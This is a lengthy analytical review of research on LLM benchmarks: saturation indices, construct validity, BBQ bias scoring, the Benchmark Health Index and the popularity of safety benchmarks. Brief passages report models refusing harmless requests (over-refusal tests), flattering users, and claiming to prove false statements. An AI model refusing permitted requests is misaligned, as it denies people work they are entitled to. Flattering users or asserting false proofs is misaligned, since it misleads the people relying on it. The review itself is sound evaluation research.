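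Comparing the best model with the fifth best also exaggerates the gap, because the evaluator picks the two after seeing the scores. Five equally good models with independent results would typically show a gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth. With α = 1, that gives an index of about 0.08, which would count as low saturation even though the models are equally good. So α = 1 doesn't work with these categories either. Setting α to 0.5 leads to the opposite error on some larger tests. LiveCodeBench's gap of 3.9 points is about 2.9 ordinary standard errors, more than chance would usually produce among five equal models, yet its index falls in the "high" saturation category.

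### What the sixty benchmarks showed

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or nearly half, had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top category. This result depends on those settings. A larger α would lower the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ, and a smaller one would raise it. The sample also consists mostly of well-known text benchmarks, many of them chosen because they appeared in at least five developer reports, so the proportion is weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

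Akhtar and colleagues then used a regression to find which properties of a benchmark go with saturation. Age and the number of items had the most consistent effects when considered alongside language, answer format, adoption and other properties. On its own, age showed a weak trend that was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The researchers suggest that age matters because developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed benchmark. Older benchmarks may also have been easier from the start, because their makers wrote them for weaker models. Leaderboard results from a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

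Larger tests had lower saturation, but this follows partly from the formula. For any given pair of scores, quadrupling the number of items doubles R² and lowers the index. The practical advice still holds because a larger test measures finer differences, but the correlation is not independent evidence for that advice.

The study found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although keeping test items secret should slow saturation by preventing contamination. This is the easiest of its findings to read too much into, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a standard exact test on the counts would not have found a significant difference (p ≈ 0.11). The researchers reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but four private benchmarks are too few to justify that conclusion.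 Their more modest advice, that secrecy alone is no guarantee against saturation, is reasonable.

They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. After adjusting for age, they found no significant association between saturation and adoption, whether measured by citations or by appearances in company reports.

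### Saturated, stagnant or solved

The index measures only whether the top models are indistinguishable, not whether they are close to the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked cases, 0.99, but its top models score only around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. The count of 29 may therefore include benchmarks where top scores have stagnated below the ceiling.

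The formula even makes a test look slightly better at telling models apart when scores are close to 100%, where there is little room left for improvement. This happens because chance variation is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so the same gap counts for more at high scores. On a 500-item test, a one-point gap between the first and fifth models gives an index of 0.92 when scores are around 99%, and 0.99 when they are around 80%. Anyone using the index to decide whether a test can still separate the best models needs to check the scores too.

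A test can remain unsaturated even when a model is capable of solving its problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sorted competition problems by difficulty and found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved more than 67% of those in a fairly hard band. It solved every one at least once in four attempts, so it lacked only reliability. A score for the best of four attempts would have made this band look saturated, while the usual single-attempt score still left room for improvement. The best-of-four score may be the relevant one for a mathematician who can check four answers, but not for someone who will act on the first.

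Models can also saturate a test without mastering the ability it is meant to measure. MathArena began with competitions whose answers a program could check, and models saturated them within a year. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA Math Olympiad, which requires written proofs, and 74% on questions drawn from new research papers. Yet *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that leading models still frequently claimed to prove false statements. A competition that checks only final answers would not have revealed this weakness, even with more problems.

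## Do widely used benchmarks measure what they say they measure?

A benchmark can separate models reliably and still mislead people who read its score as evidence of a broader ability than its items test. The current debate about this problem goes back largely to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which argues that no finite dataset can represent a general ability such as "language understanding".

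"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its name from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The rooms follow no system. One is the Carrot Room, another is the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

Raji and colleagues saw the same unsystematic design in two of the most influential benchmarks of the time. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, tested object recognition. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, an English word database that researchers in another field had built for other purposes. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE tested language understanding with a handful of tasks on English sentences. Its makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped some for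 practical reasons such as licensing. Yet Microsoft claimed "an important milestone toward general AI" when its model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor.

A finite test can still support broad conclusions if its items are a random sample from a defined population, which is how a pollster can learn a lot about a country from a thousand people. GLUE's makers could not sample this way because they had no list of all the tasks that involve understanding language. Error bars based on the number of items don't cover the kinds of task that nobody thought to include. Raji and colleagues add that a longer list of tasks would not fix this, just as more rooms would not make Grover's museum complete.

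Success on a narrow benchmark may carry over to other tasks. Raji and colleagues report that GLUE provided the first effective demonstration of BERT, an early language model, and that deep learning would not have taken off without ImageNet. The methods that succeeded on these two tests proved useful far beyond them. But people treated the scores as general before anyone had that evidence, and a test that helps researchers find good methods can still be a poor measure of what a particular model understands. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful, but want researchers to present them as tests of specific tasks and to study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing errors or varying the test items systematically.

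### What benchmark papers define and check

Raji and colleagues argued from two main examples. Bean and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and automated screening, and had 29 experts assess what remained.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the concept their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) with a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still better than none, since it at least tells readers what the makers had in mind.

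Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, all the items came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Convenient items can share a feature that other items lack. For example, AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on such problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

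Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, one model's lead over another might be noise. If it is, it isn't evidence of better reasoning, even if the benchmark's makers defined reasoning well.

The reviewers use GSM8K as a worked example and call it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers wrote new problems instead of reusing old ones, explained what they wanted to test and reported results over several runs. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer does not show which skill failed. The reviewers' main reservation is that some people treat a GSM8K score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

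These percentages describe what the papers reported, which is only indirect evidence of how well the tests work. A benchmark with no stated definition may still measure something useful. The judgements were also fairly subjective. Two reviewers assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it weights famous and obscure tests equally.

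### Five popular tests of general knowledge

Baack and colleagues looked more closely at five of the tests that companies report most often, comparing the makers' stated aim for each test with the subjects its questions cover.

| Benchmark | Stated aim | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Support experiments on overseeing AI when its answers are hard to check | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
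| MMMU | Test college-level knowledge and "deliberate reasoning" on questions with images | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, humanities and social science 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Extend MMLU with harder questions that focus more on reasoning | Mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9%, engineering 8%, nine other categories 52% |
| MMLU | Measure models' knowledge across many fields | Science, technology and mathematics 33%, humanities 23%, social sciences 21%, other 23% |
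| Humanity's Last Exam | Test closed-ended questions at the edge of scientific knowledge | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% |

The researchers conclude that all five benchmarks concentrate heavily on science and mathematics. That is clearly true of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but it is an exaggeration for MMLU, where the humanities and social sciences together make up 44% of the questions.

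GPQA Diamond has the widest gap between its original purpose and its current use. Its makers wanted to help researchers study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor can't easily check. These experiments need questions whose answers experts know but other people can't work out or look up. A non-expert tries to judge an AI's answer, and researchers compare that judgement with the experts' answer. The experiments would mainly measure how well the non-expert judges, but companies use GPQA Diamond to report how often the model is right.

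*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the makers of GPQA selected its questions. The full set has 448 multiple-choice questions. Experts in the relevant field got 65% of them right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The makers chose these questions partly because experts answered them correctly, so comparing a model's Diamond score with the experts' 65% on the full set is misleading.

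GPQA Diamond has since become a common test for comparing models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares three groups of models on seven general-purpose tests, and GPQA Diamond is the only one with a reported score in every group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1% and the best Indian model, Sarvam-105B, scored 78.7%. That gap is good evidence of how well the models answer hard multiple-choice questions in chemistry and physics, which make up 90% of the test. It is much weaker evidence of their general intelligence, and no evidence of their ability in law or history.

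Using a test for a new purpose isn't wrong in itself, but the new use needs its own justification. The makers had good reason to want questions that people could not answer with a search engine. Companies and researchers often take the same property as a sign that the questions require reasoning. As Baack and colleagues point out, a fact can be hard to find without being hard to think about. A model that has read the right specialist paper may simply remember the answer. (They also suggest that a high score implies a model has outgrown human oversight. This seems strained, because few people who read an announcement know why the test exists.)

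The papers introducing the five tests all distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. MMLU was designed to measure what a model had learned from its training data. MMLU-Pro adds six wrong options to each question's original four and includes more problems meant to require reasoning. Its paper treats mathematics and physics as reasoning subjects, and history and law as knowledge subjects. This division is doubtful, since a lawyer applying a rule to an unfamiliar case is also reasoning.

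Baack and colleagues think the vagueness comes partly from benchmark makers' interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which would match at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Neither the tests nor the framework behind them specifies which adults or which tasks, so this goal has the same weakness that Raji and colleagues found in GLUE. "Humanity's Last Exam" is more careful and warns that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI. Claims about progress towards AGI would need more support than a score even if the answer keys were perfect, and those of Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU contain errors.

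### Can the scores separate knowledge from reasoning?

Desai and colleagues tested whether labels such as "knowledge" and "reasoning" correspond to any difference in how models score. They ran 53 models, from small open-weight models to the leading commercial ones, on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, based mainly on what each benchmark's makers said it measured. They excluded four benchmarks that were saturated and four that depended too much on the format of the answer, leaving 48 for the main analysis.

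The study ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. If the benchmarks' labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), while a reasoning test and a knowledge test should produce less similar ones (discriminant validity).

Rankings use only total scores, so the researchers also analysed individual answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and predicts

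P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model has a 73% chance of answering an item correctly if its ability is 1 above the item's difficulty, and a 27% chance if its ability is 1 below.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should barely improve the prediction. The researchers measured prediction quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. This analysis covered the 37 benchmarks whose items they could mark simply as right or wrong.

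Neither method clearly separated knowledge from reasoning. Apart from summarisation, which was distinct, capability tests with different labels correlated as strongly on average as tests with the same label. In the item-level analysis, modelling separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. So a reasoning test had slightly more in common with a knowledge test than with another reasoning test. The knowledge tests were more alike, with an improvement of only 0.002, which hints at some difference between knowledge and reasoning, though all of these improvements are small.

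Desai and colleagues warn that a single general ability may be causing the correlations. If a knowledge test and a reasoning test each correlate at 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because large models do well on both and small models do badly on both. The open-weight models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so size could easily have this effect.

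Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of results from Hugging Face's leaderboard. The standard statistical model for finding abilities behind test scores produced one dominant factor, which looked like a stand-in for model size. That factor disappeared when Kearns added size to the statistical model. The remaining ability estimates also predicted scores on new tests better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

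The result therefore leaves open whether knowledge and reasoning are distinct abilities in language models. It shows that ranking a very mixed group of models is a poor way to tell the two apart. Someone choosing between two models of similar size might still find one stronger in knowledge and the other in reasoning. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the general factor before comparing benchmarks, but they have not done so. They found the same pattern when they analyzed models released before and after October 2024 separately, but a split by date does not remove differences in size.

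The study also has little direct evidence about the tests companies now report most often. Of the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025, it includes only MMLU and MATH, and its MATH sample has only 30 items. It is still unknown whether GPQA Diamond measures anything that MMLU doesn't.

### Safety tests that disagree

Safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently. For bias, refusal (declining harmful requests) and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), correlations between tests of the same concept were often close to zero or negative. On average, such correlations were 0.29 lower for safety than for capability.

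Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues draw a comparison with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs. The signs need not go together, but the total is still useful. "Bias" may likewise cover several kinds of behaviour, and a model can avoid one while showing another. If so, a company that reports a single bias test has measured only one part of bias, even if the test is excellent.

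The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and some are very broad. Their "unsafe behaviour" group combines tests of flattery with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. There is no obvious reason why a model that flatters users should also answer more questions about dangerous chemicals correctly. WMDP scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so a low score could mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it declines to share it.

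Over-refusal tests show that a safety benchmark can measure something distinct. Their makers designed them to catch models that refuse harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal tests can't detect. The two kinds of test had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off the makers had expected.

### The effect of the scoring format

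The way a test collects and marks answers can influence the ranking as much as its subject does. One example is bAbI, a set of simple puzzles that Desai and colleagues excluded. Their prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", so models that followed the instruction could not get those items right. On those items, 47 of the models scored zero.

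To measure the effect more generally, the researchers ran a regression on pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. It predicted how strongly the two tests in a pair would correlate, based on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by another AI model. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When the researchers reduced the formats to two groups, tests with an AI judge and all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

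These numbers are less decisive than they look because format and concept nearly coincide in this group. According to the study's list of scoring methods, every test with an AI judge is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests use an AI judge. The regression therefore has little information for separating the effect of format from that of concept. The exception is a multiple-choice test, and its ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests. This supports the researchers' view, but it is only one test.

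The bias tests offer better evidence, because several of them give separate scores for race and gender. If the gender scores measured gender bias, those from two different tests should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from the same test. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with a large difference in average correlation (0.72). Some of the correlation between race and gender scores may be real, since a model with little racial bias may also have little gender bias. But that would not explain why the gender scores from different tests correlate so weakly.

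### BBQ and the difference between accuracy and bias

BBQ is a sensible test, but it can end up measuring the wrong thing when people report the wrong number from it. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) generated its 58,492 items from 325 templates, each based on a documented stereotype. In one item, the new members of a book club meet its two organisers, who are 78 and 22. The question is who was forgetful, and the options are the 78-year-old, the 22-year-old and some version of "unknown". The passage doesn't include this information, so "unknown" is correct. A longer version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some of the members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer.

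Both versions reward careful reading. In the short one, a model has to recognize that information is missing, and in the long one it has to find that information. A model that picks the 78-year-old may be relying on a stereotype or may have misread the text, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two errors. A model that has absorbed the stereotype but reads well still gets a perfect score.

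Parrish and colleagues foresaw this problem and provided a separate bias score. For the long version, they take the answers other than "unknown" and calculate

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The result is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The score for the short version is this result multiplied by (1 − accuracy), because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent.

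Suppose two models each answer 100 short items and get 80 right. If 19 of the first model's 20 errors fit the stereotype, its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 19/20 − 1) = 0.18. If only 10 of the second model's errors do, its score is 0. The models are equally accurate, but only the first shows a consistent bias.

A more accurate model can be more likely to follow a stereotype when it makes a mistake. In the original tests, the least accurate model, RoBERTa-Base, got 61.4% of all items right, and 56% of its errors on the short items matched the stereotype. The most accurate model, UnifiedQA, got 77.8% of all items right, but 76% of its errors on the short items matched the stereotype.

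In Desai and colleagues' comparison, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Their data can't separate reasoning from knowledge or general ability, so the safer conclusion is that BBQ accuracy largely reflects how capable a model is. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so the method does not make every safety test look like a capability test.

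The finding matters because companies report little else about bias. Desai and colleagues checked eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and found BBQ accuracy in three. BBQ was the only bias test reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Three releases are weak evidence of a common practice, but in those cases a reader could easily have mistaken an improvement in reading for one in fairness.

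Companies could also report the bias score with almost no extra work, since it uses the same answers. But Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased, because most categories have only 25 templates and all the templates concern stereotypes in the English-speaking United States.

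## Are popular benchmarks better measuring instruments than obscure ones?

The Benchmark Health Index is the largest study to compare how widely benchmarks are used with how well they measure. Zhu and colleagues rated 158 benchmarks using the scores that developers published for 117 models. They found that widely reported benchmarks separate models slightly better than other benchmarks do, but don't have more room left for higher scores.

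The index comes from SKYEVAL, in Beijing, and Alibaba's DAMO Academy. Alibaba also builds models whose scores are part of the data. The code and data are public, so readers can recompute the ranking themselves.

### How the Benchmark Health Index works

Zhu and colleagues found 416 benchmarks in the models' technical reports and kept the 158 that had scores from at least three models. They rated each one from 0 to 1 on discrimination, headroom and adoption.

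The discrimination score is a weighted average of two measures. The first is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the score range. The second is the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, which keeps a few extreme models from dominating. The researchers first rescale each measure so that the lowest of the 158 benchmarks gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The published figures imply weights of about 55% for the spread and 45% for the pairs. On AIME 2025, the spread is 34 points and 89% of pairs differ by more than the 2% threshold, which gives a discrimination score of 0.69.

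The headroom score, which the index calls "anti-saturation", depends mainly on the average reported score, with stronger models counting for more:

static headroom = 1 − (sum of score × capability) / (sum of capability)

This makes up 80% of the headroom score. For the other 20%, the researchers fit a straight line to the scores over time and estimate how much room will remain in 30 days. AIME 2025 gets 0.12 because the weighted average of its reported scores is about 89%. Its best scores are around 99%, so the index overstates the room left at the top.

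Zhu and colleagues estimate a model's capability as the share of comparisons it wins against the other models on every benchmark except the one they are rating. Leaving out that benchmark prevents its own scores from determining how much each model counts. They then lower the estimate somewhat for models with few published scores.

The adoption score uses the same capability estimates:

adoption = √(capability of the models with a score on the benchmark / capability of all 117 models)

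AIME 2025 has scores from 61 models, which account for about 52% of the total capability, so its adoption score is √0.52 = 0.72. Humanity's Last Exam has scores from only 56 models, but they are stronger on average and account for about 59% of the total, so its score is 0.77.

The final index is a weighted average of the scores for discrimination (33%), headroom (36%) and adoption (32%). A statistical procedure sets these weights. It gives more weight to a score that varies widely between benchmarks and overlaps little with the other two.

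### How adoption relates to discrimination and headroom

The number of models scored on a benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.24 with discrimination and −0.03 with headroom. Zhu and colleagues also report consistently weak correlations between capability-weighted adoption and both of these scores.

If popularity and quality both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, these numbers imply that when two of the 158 benchmarks are picked at random, the one that more models report has about a 58% chance of having the higher discrimination score and a 49% chance of having more headroom, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

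The five most popular benchmarks, by number of models with scores, are GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and version 6 of LiveCodeBench. All five are in the top third for discrimination. Their headroom scores range from 0.12 to 0.63, so popularity gives little indication of how much headroom a benchmark has.

The link between popularity and discrimination (0.24) may come partly from how the index measures spread. Three models drawn at random from a large group typically span only about half the distance between the group's 10th and 90th percentiles. A benchmark with scores for only three models will therefore tend to show a smaller spread than one with scores for sixty, even if both are equally good at separating models. This favours popular benchmarks, which have scores for more models.

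The scores of obscure benchmarks are also erratic because few models have been tested on them. SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, ranks second in the index based on results from three models. Such random errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between popularity and discrimination could also be stronger than 0.24.

A more basic problem with the 2% threshold is that it depends on the range of scores, not the number of items. On AIME 2025, the threshold cannot exceed 2 points, and one problem is worth more than that. The index therefore counts two models as separated when they differ by a single problem, although a lead that small on a single run could easily be due to chance. It measures how far apart the reported scores are, but not whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

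The near-zero correlation between adoption and headroom may also hide differences between subjects. Benchmarks with higher adoption scores tend to have less headroom in mathematics (a correlation of −0.22), but more among tests of agents (0.30) and tests based on practical applications (0.21). Zhu and colleagues suggest that models quickly absorb the patterns in a popular mathematics test, while complex tasks stay difficult for longer. But the 158 benchmarks cover 13 domains, so each group is small and chance could easily produce correlations of this size.

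### AIME 2025 and ZeroBench

A comparison of individual benchmarks shows how little popularity determines a benchmark's rank in the index:

| Benchmark | Models with a score | Discrimination | Headroom score | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1 |
| ZeroBench | 6 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 13 |
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 16 |
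| DocVQA | 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 158 |

ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, ranks nine places above AIME 2025, although only a tenth as many models have reported scores on it. Those scores average about 14%, compared with 89% for AIME 2025, so models have far more room to improve on ZeroBench. Zhu and colleagues conclude that its limited use understates its technical value and that it should be reported more systematically.

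That may be right, but six models are weak evidence, and low scores do not prove that a test is good, because models can also fail when questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Obscurity is no sign of quality either. DocVQA, which asks questions about document images, has scores from only five models and ranks last, rating low on both discrimination and headroom.

The overall ranks also understate the contrast between AIME 2025 and ZeroBench, because the index counts adoption as part of a benchmark's health. If we remove adoption and keep the relative weights of the other two scores, AIME 2025 falls from 16th to about 70th and GPQA Diamond from 13th to about 80th, while ZeroBench rises from 7th to 3rd. In a similar check, Zhu and colleagues found that removing adoption moved benchmarks by 11 places on average and 66 at most.

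Counting adoption in the index is reasonable for someone choosing a test to compare a model with many others. But a high rank is poor evidence that a popular benchmark measures well, because its popularity helped produce the rank. The number of models scored on a benchmark correlates at 0.40 with the overall index, much higher than its correlation with either technical score.

The same circularity affects Zhu and colleagues' check of the index itself. They compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated, whose index averaged 0.23, with five still in use at the frontier, whose index averaged 0.61. However, they chose the frontier group partly because those benchmarks still appear in recent reports, and appearing there raises a benchmark's index. They acknowledge that the comparison shows only that the results look plausible, since nobody has an independent measure of benchmark health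 to check them against.

The ranking is fairly stable from month to month. When the researchers added 16 more models in June 2026, the old and new rankings of the benchmarks included in both versions had a correlation of 0.98, though three of the original top ten dropped out of that group. This stability doesn't show that the ranking is accurate, because a fault in both sets of data would not change it.

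The index can't detect answer-key errors, because it uses only reported scores, which don't show whether the official answers are correct. Errors can also raise a benchmark's headroom score. Suppose a tenth of the items in a test have the wrong official answer. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, and the index would count the missing 10 points as room for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam, which contains such errors, has one of the higher headroom scores and ranks first overall.

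### Citations, developer reports and age

Older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations, and models have had more time to improve on them. Age could therefore link popularity to saturation even if neither affects the other. Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age in their study of 60 text benchmarks, which compared citations and appearances in developers' reports with a saturation index, where a higher number means more saturation.

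Before any adjustment for age, the more heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated. After the adjustment, none of the correlations was statistically significant:

- appearances in developers' reports: 0.05 (p = 0.73)
- total citations: 0.22 (p = 0.12)
- growth in citations: 0.13 (p = 0.37)

The correlation for developers' reports is very close to zero, which agrees with the Health Index, although the two studies define adoption and saturation differently. The result for citations is less clear. With 60 benchmarks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate tendency for heavily cited benchmarks to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and cumulative exposure explain saturation better than adoption alone does.

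Adjusting for age is appropriate when asking whether popularity itself makes a benchmark less able to separate models. The unadjusted result is more relevant to someone choosing a test today, who wants to know whether a heavily cited benchmark can still separate the best models. If it can't, it is a poor choice whether its popularity or its age is responsible.

The Health Index's count of models with a score on a benchmark depends much less on the benchmark's age, because it includes only models released since the start of 2025. Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.02 between age and this count. Among benchmarks less than six months old, however, the correlation was 0.62, because developers need time to pick up a new test. A count taken soon after release will therefore make a good benchmark look obscure.

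Citations also depend on things unrelated to measurement. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) lists citations and GitHub stars for a selection of benchmarks but warns that these counts are only rough signals. It says citations also reflect the publication venue, the size of the research community and current trends.

### What goes with popularity among safety benchmarks

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that popular safety benchmarks share. They studied 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve tested jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), thirteen tested hallucination (false statements presented as fact), and six tested prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). They measured popularity mainly by citations per day, excluding self-citations,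 and also by the stars each benchmark's code received on GitHub.

They ran two programs that check the code for errors, complexity and style. Two doctoral students also tried to run every available benchmark, with a limit of four hours each. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks ran without changes, and 16% had flawless installation instructions.

A benchmark's popularity was most clearly linked to its authors' fame. Chu and colleagues took the highest h-index among each paper's authors (an h-index of 40 means that 40 of a researcher's papers have at least 40 citations each). It correlated at 0.71 with the paper's citations per day and at 0.73 with its total citations. The highest citation count among the authors correlated at 0.58 with GitHub stars.

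No measure of coding standards or maintenance correlated significantly with popularity. Benchmarks with runnable code did receive more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Only about three of the 31 papers supplied code that would not run, too few to test whether working code attracts more citations than broken code.

The study found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks with and without industry authors (p = 0.83), or between benchmarks with different publication statuses (p = 0.07). The second p-value is close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so a larger study might find a difference. Benchmarks from higher-ranked universities had more maintainable code, but the authors' fame was not significantly associated with code quality.

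The study could easily have missed moderate correlations between code quality and popularity, because only 27 benchmarks had public repositories. With 27 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.38 to be significant at the usual threshold, and the researchers used a stricter one because they ran many tests. They calculated that their sample was large enough for some comparisons between benchmark papers and other papers, but that calculation doesn't cover these correlations.

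Code quality is also only loosely related to how well a benchmark measures, since tidy code can deliver badly chosen questions. But code that needs repairs can make results harder to compare. Six of the 27 repositories had problems with their version of OpenAI's programming library, and the two testers fixed these problems in different ways. Two research teams might therefore run slightly different programs and report the results as coming from the same benchmark.

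Popularity may be linked to famous authors because researchers notice and cite benchmarks with names they recognise, or because prominent researchers make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no measure of scientific quality. Their study gives good reason to think that polished code doesn't make a benchmark more popular, but it leaves open whether good questions do.

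### The BetterBench scores for MMLU and GPQA

An earlier study, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), rated 24 benchmarks on a wider set of features, using 46 criteria drawn from published research and interviews. The criteria include whether the makers define what they are testing, involve experts in the subject, provide a script that reproduces their results, and name a contact person. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its scores.

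MMLU came last in Reuel and colleagues' assessment, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. They consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. Yet the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both tests without mentioning any difference in quality, so readers of those announcements had no reason to trust one score more than the other.

This comparison shows that popular benchmarks can differ greatly in quality, at least by these criteria. It doesn't show whether popular benchmarks are better or worse than obscure ones, because the researchers prioritized benchmarks already in common use.

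The "quality" scores also don't directly show how well a benchmark measures an ability. Reuel and colleagues did not assess construct validity, which they thought would require detailed work by experts in each subject. They also weighted every criterion equally, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability being tested. MMLU's low score is good evidence that its makers neglected many recommended practices, but only indirect evidence that its questions measure knowledge badly.

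Some of the criteria affect how far readers can trust a score. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the original results. Most of these benchmarks were already well known, so wide use was evidently not enough to make their developers fix such basic omissions.

### How the choice of benchmarks affects the result

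Even the least popular benchmarks in these comparisons are not very obscure. The Health Index includes only benchmarks with scores from at least three models, a rule that removed 258 of the original 416. Akhtar and colleagues also drew mainly on well-known benchmarks and acknowledge that widely adopted ones may be overrepresented.

Leaving out the most obscure benchmarks can hide a real relationship. Suppose that popularity and quality had a correlation of 0.5 across all published benchmarks, but that popularity varied only half as much in the sample as in the full set. The standard formula for this situation gives

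sample correlation = (0.5 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.28

That is close to the 0.24 that Zhu and colleagues found for discrimination, so popularity might be a more useful guide across all benchmarks than within their sample. The same explanation works less well for headroom, because a correlation of 0.5 would not shrink to −0.03.

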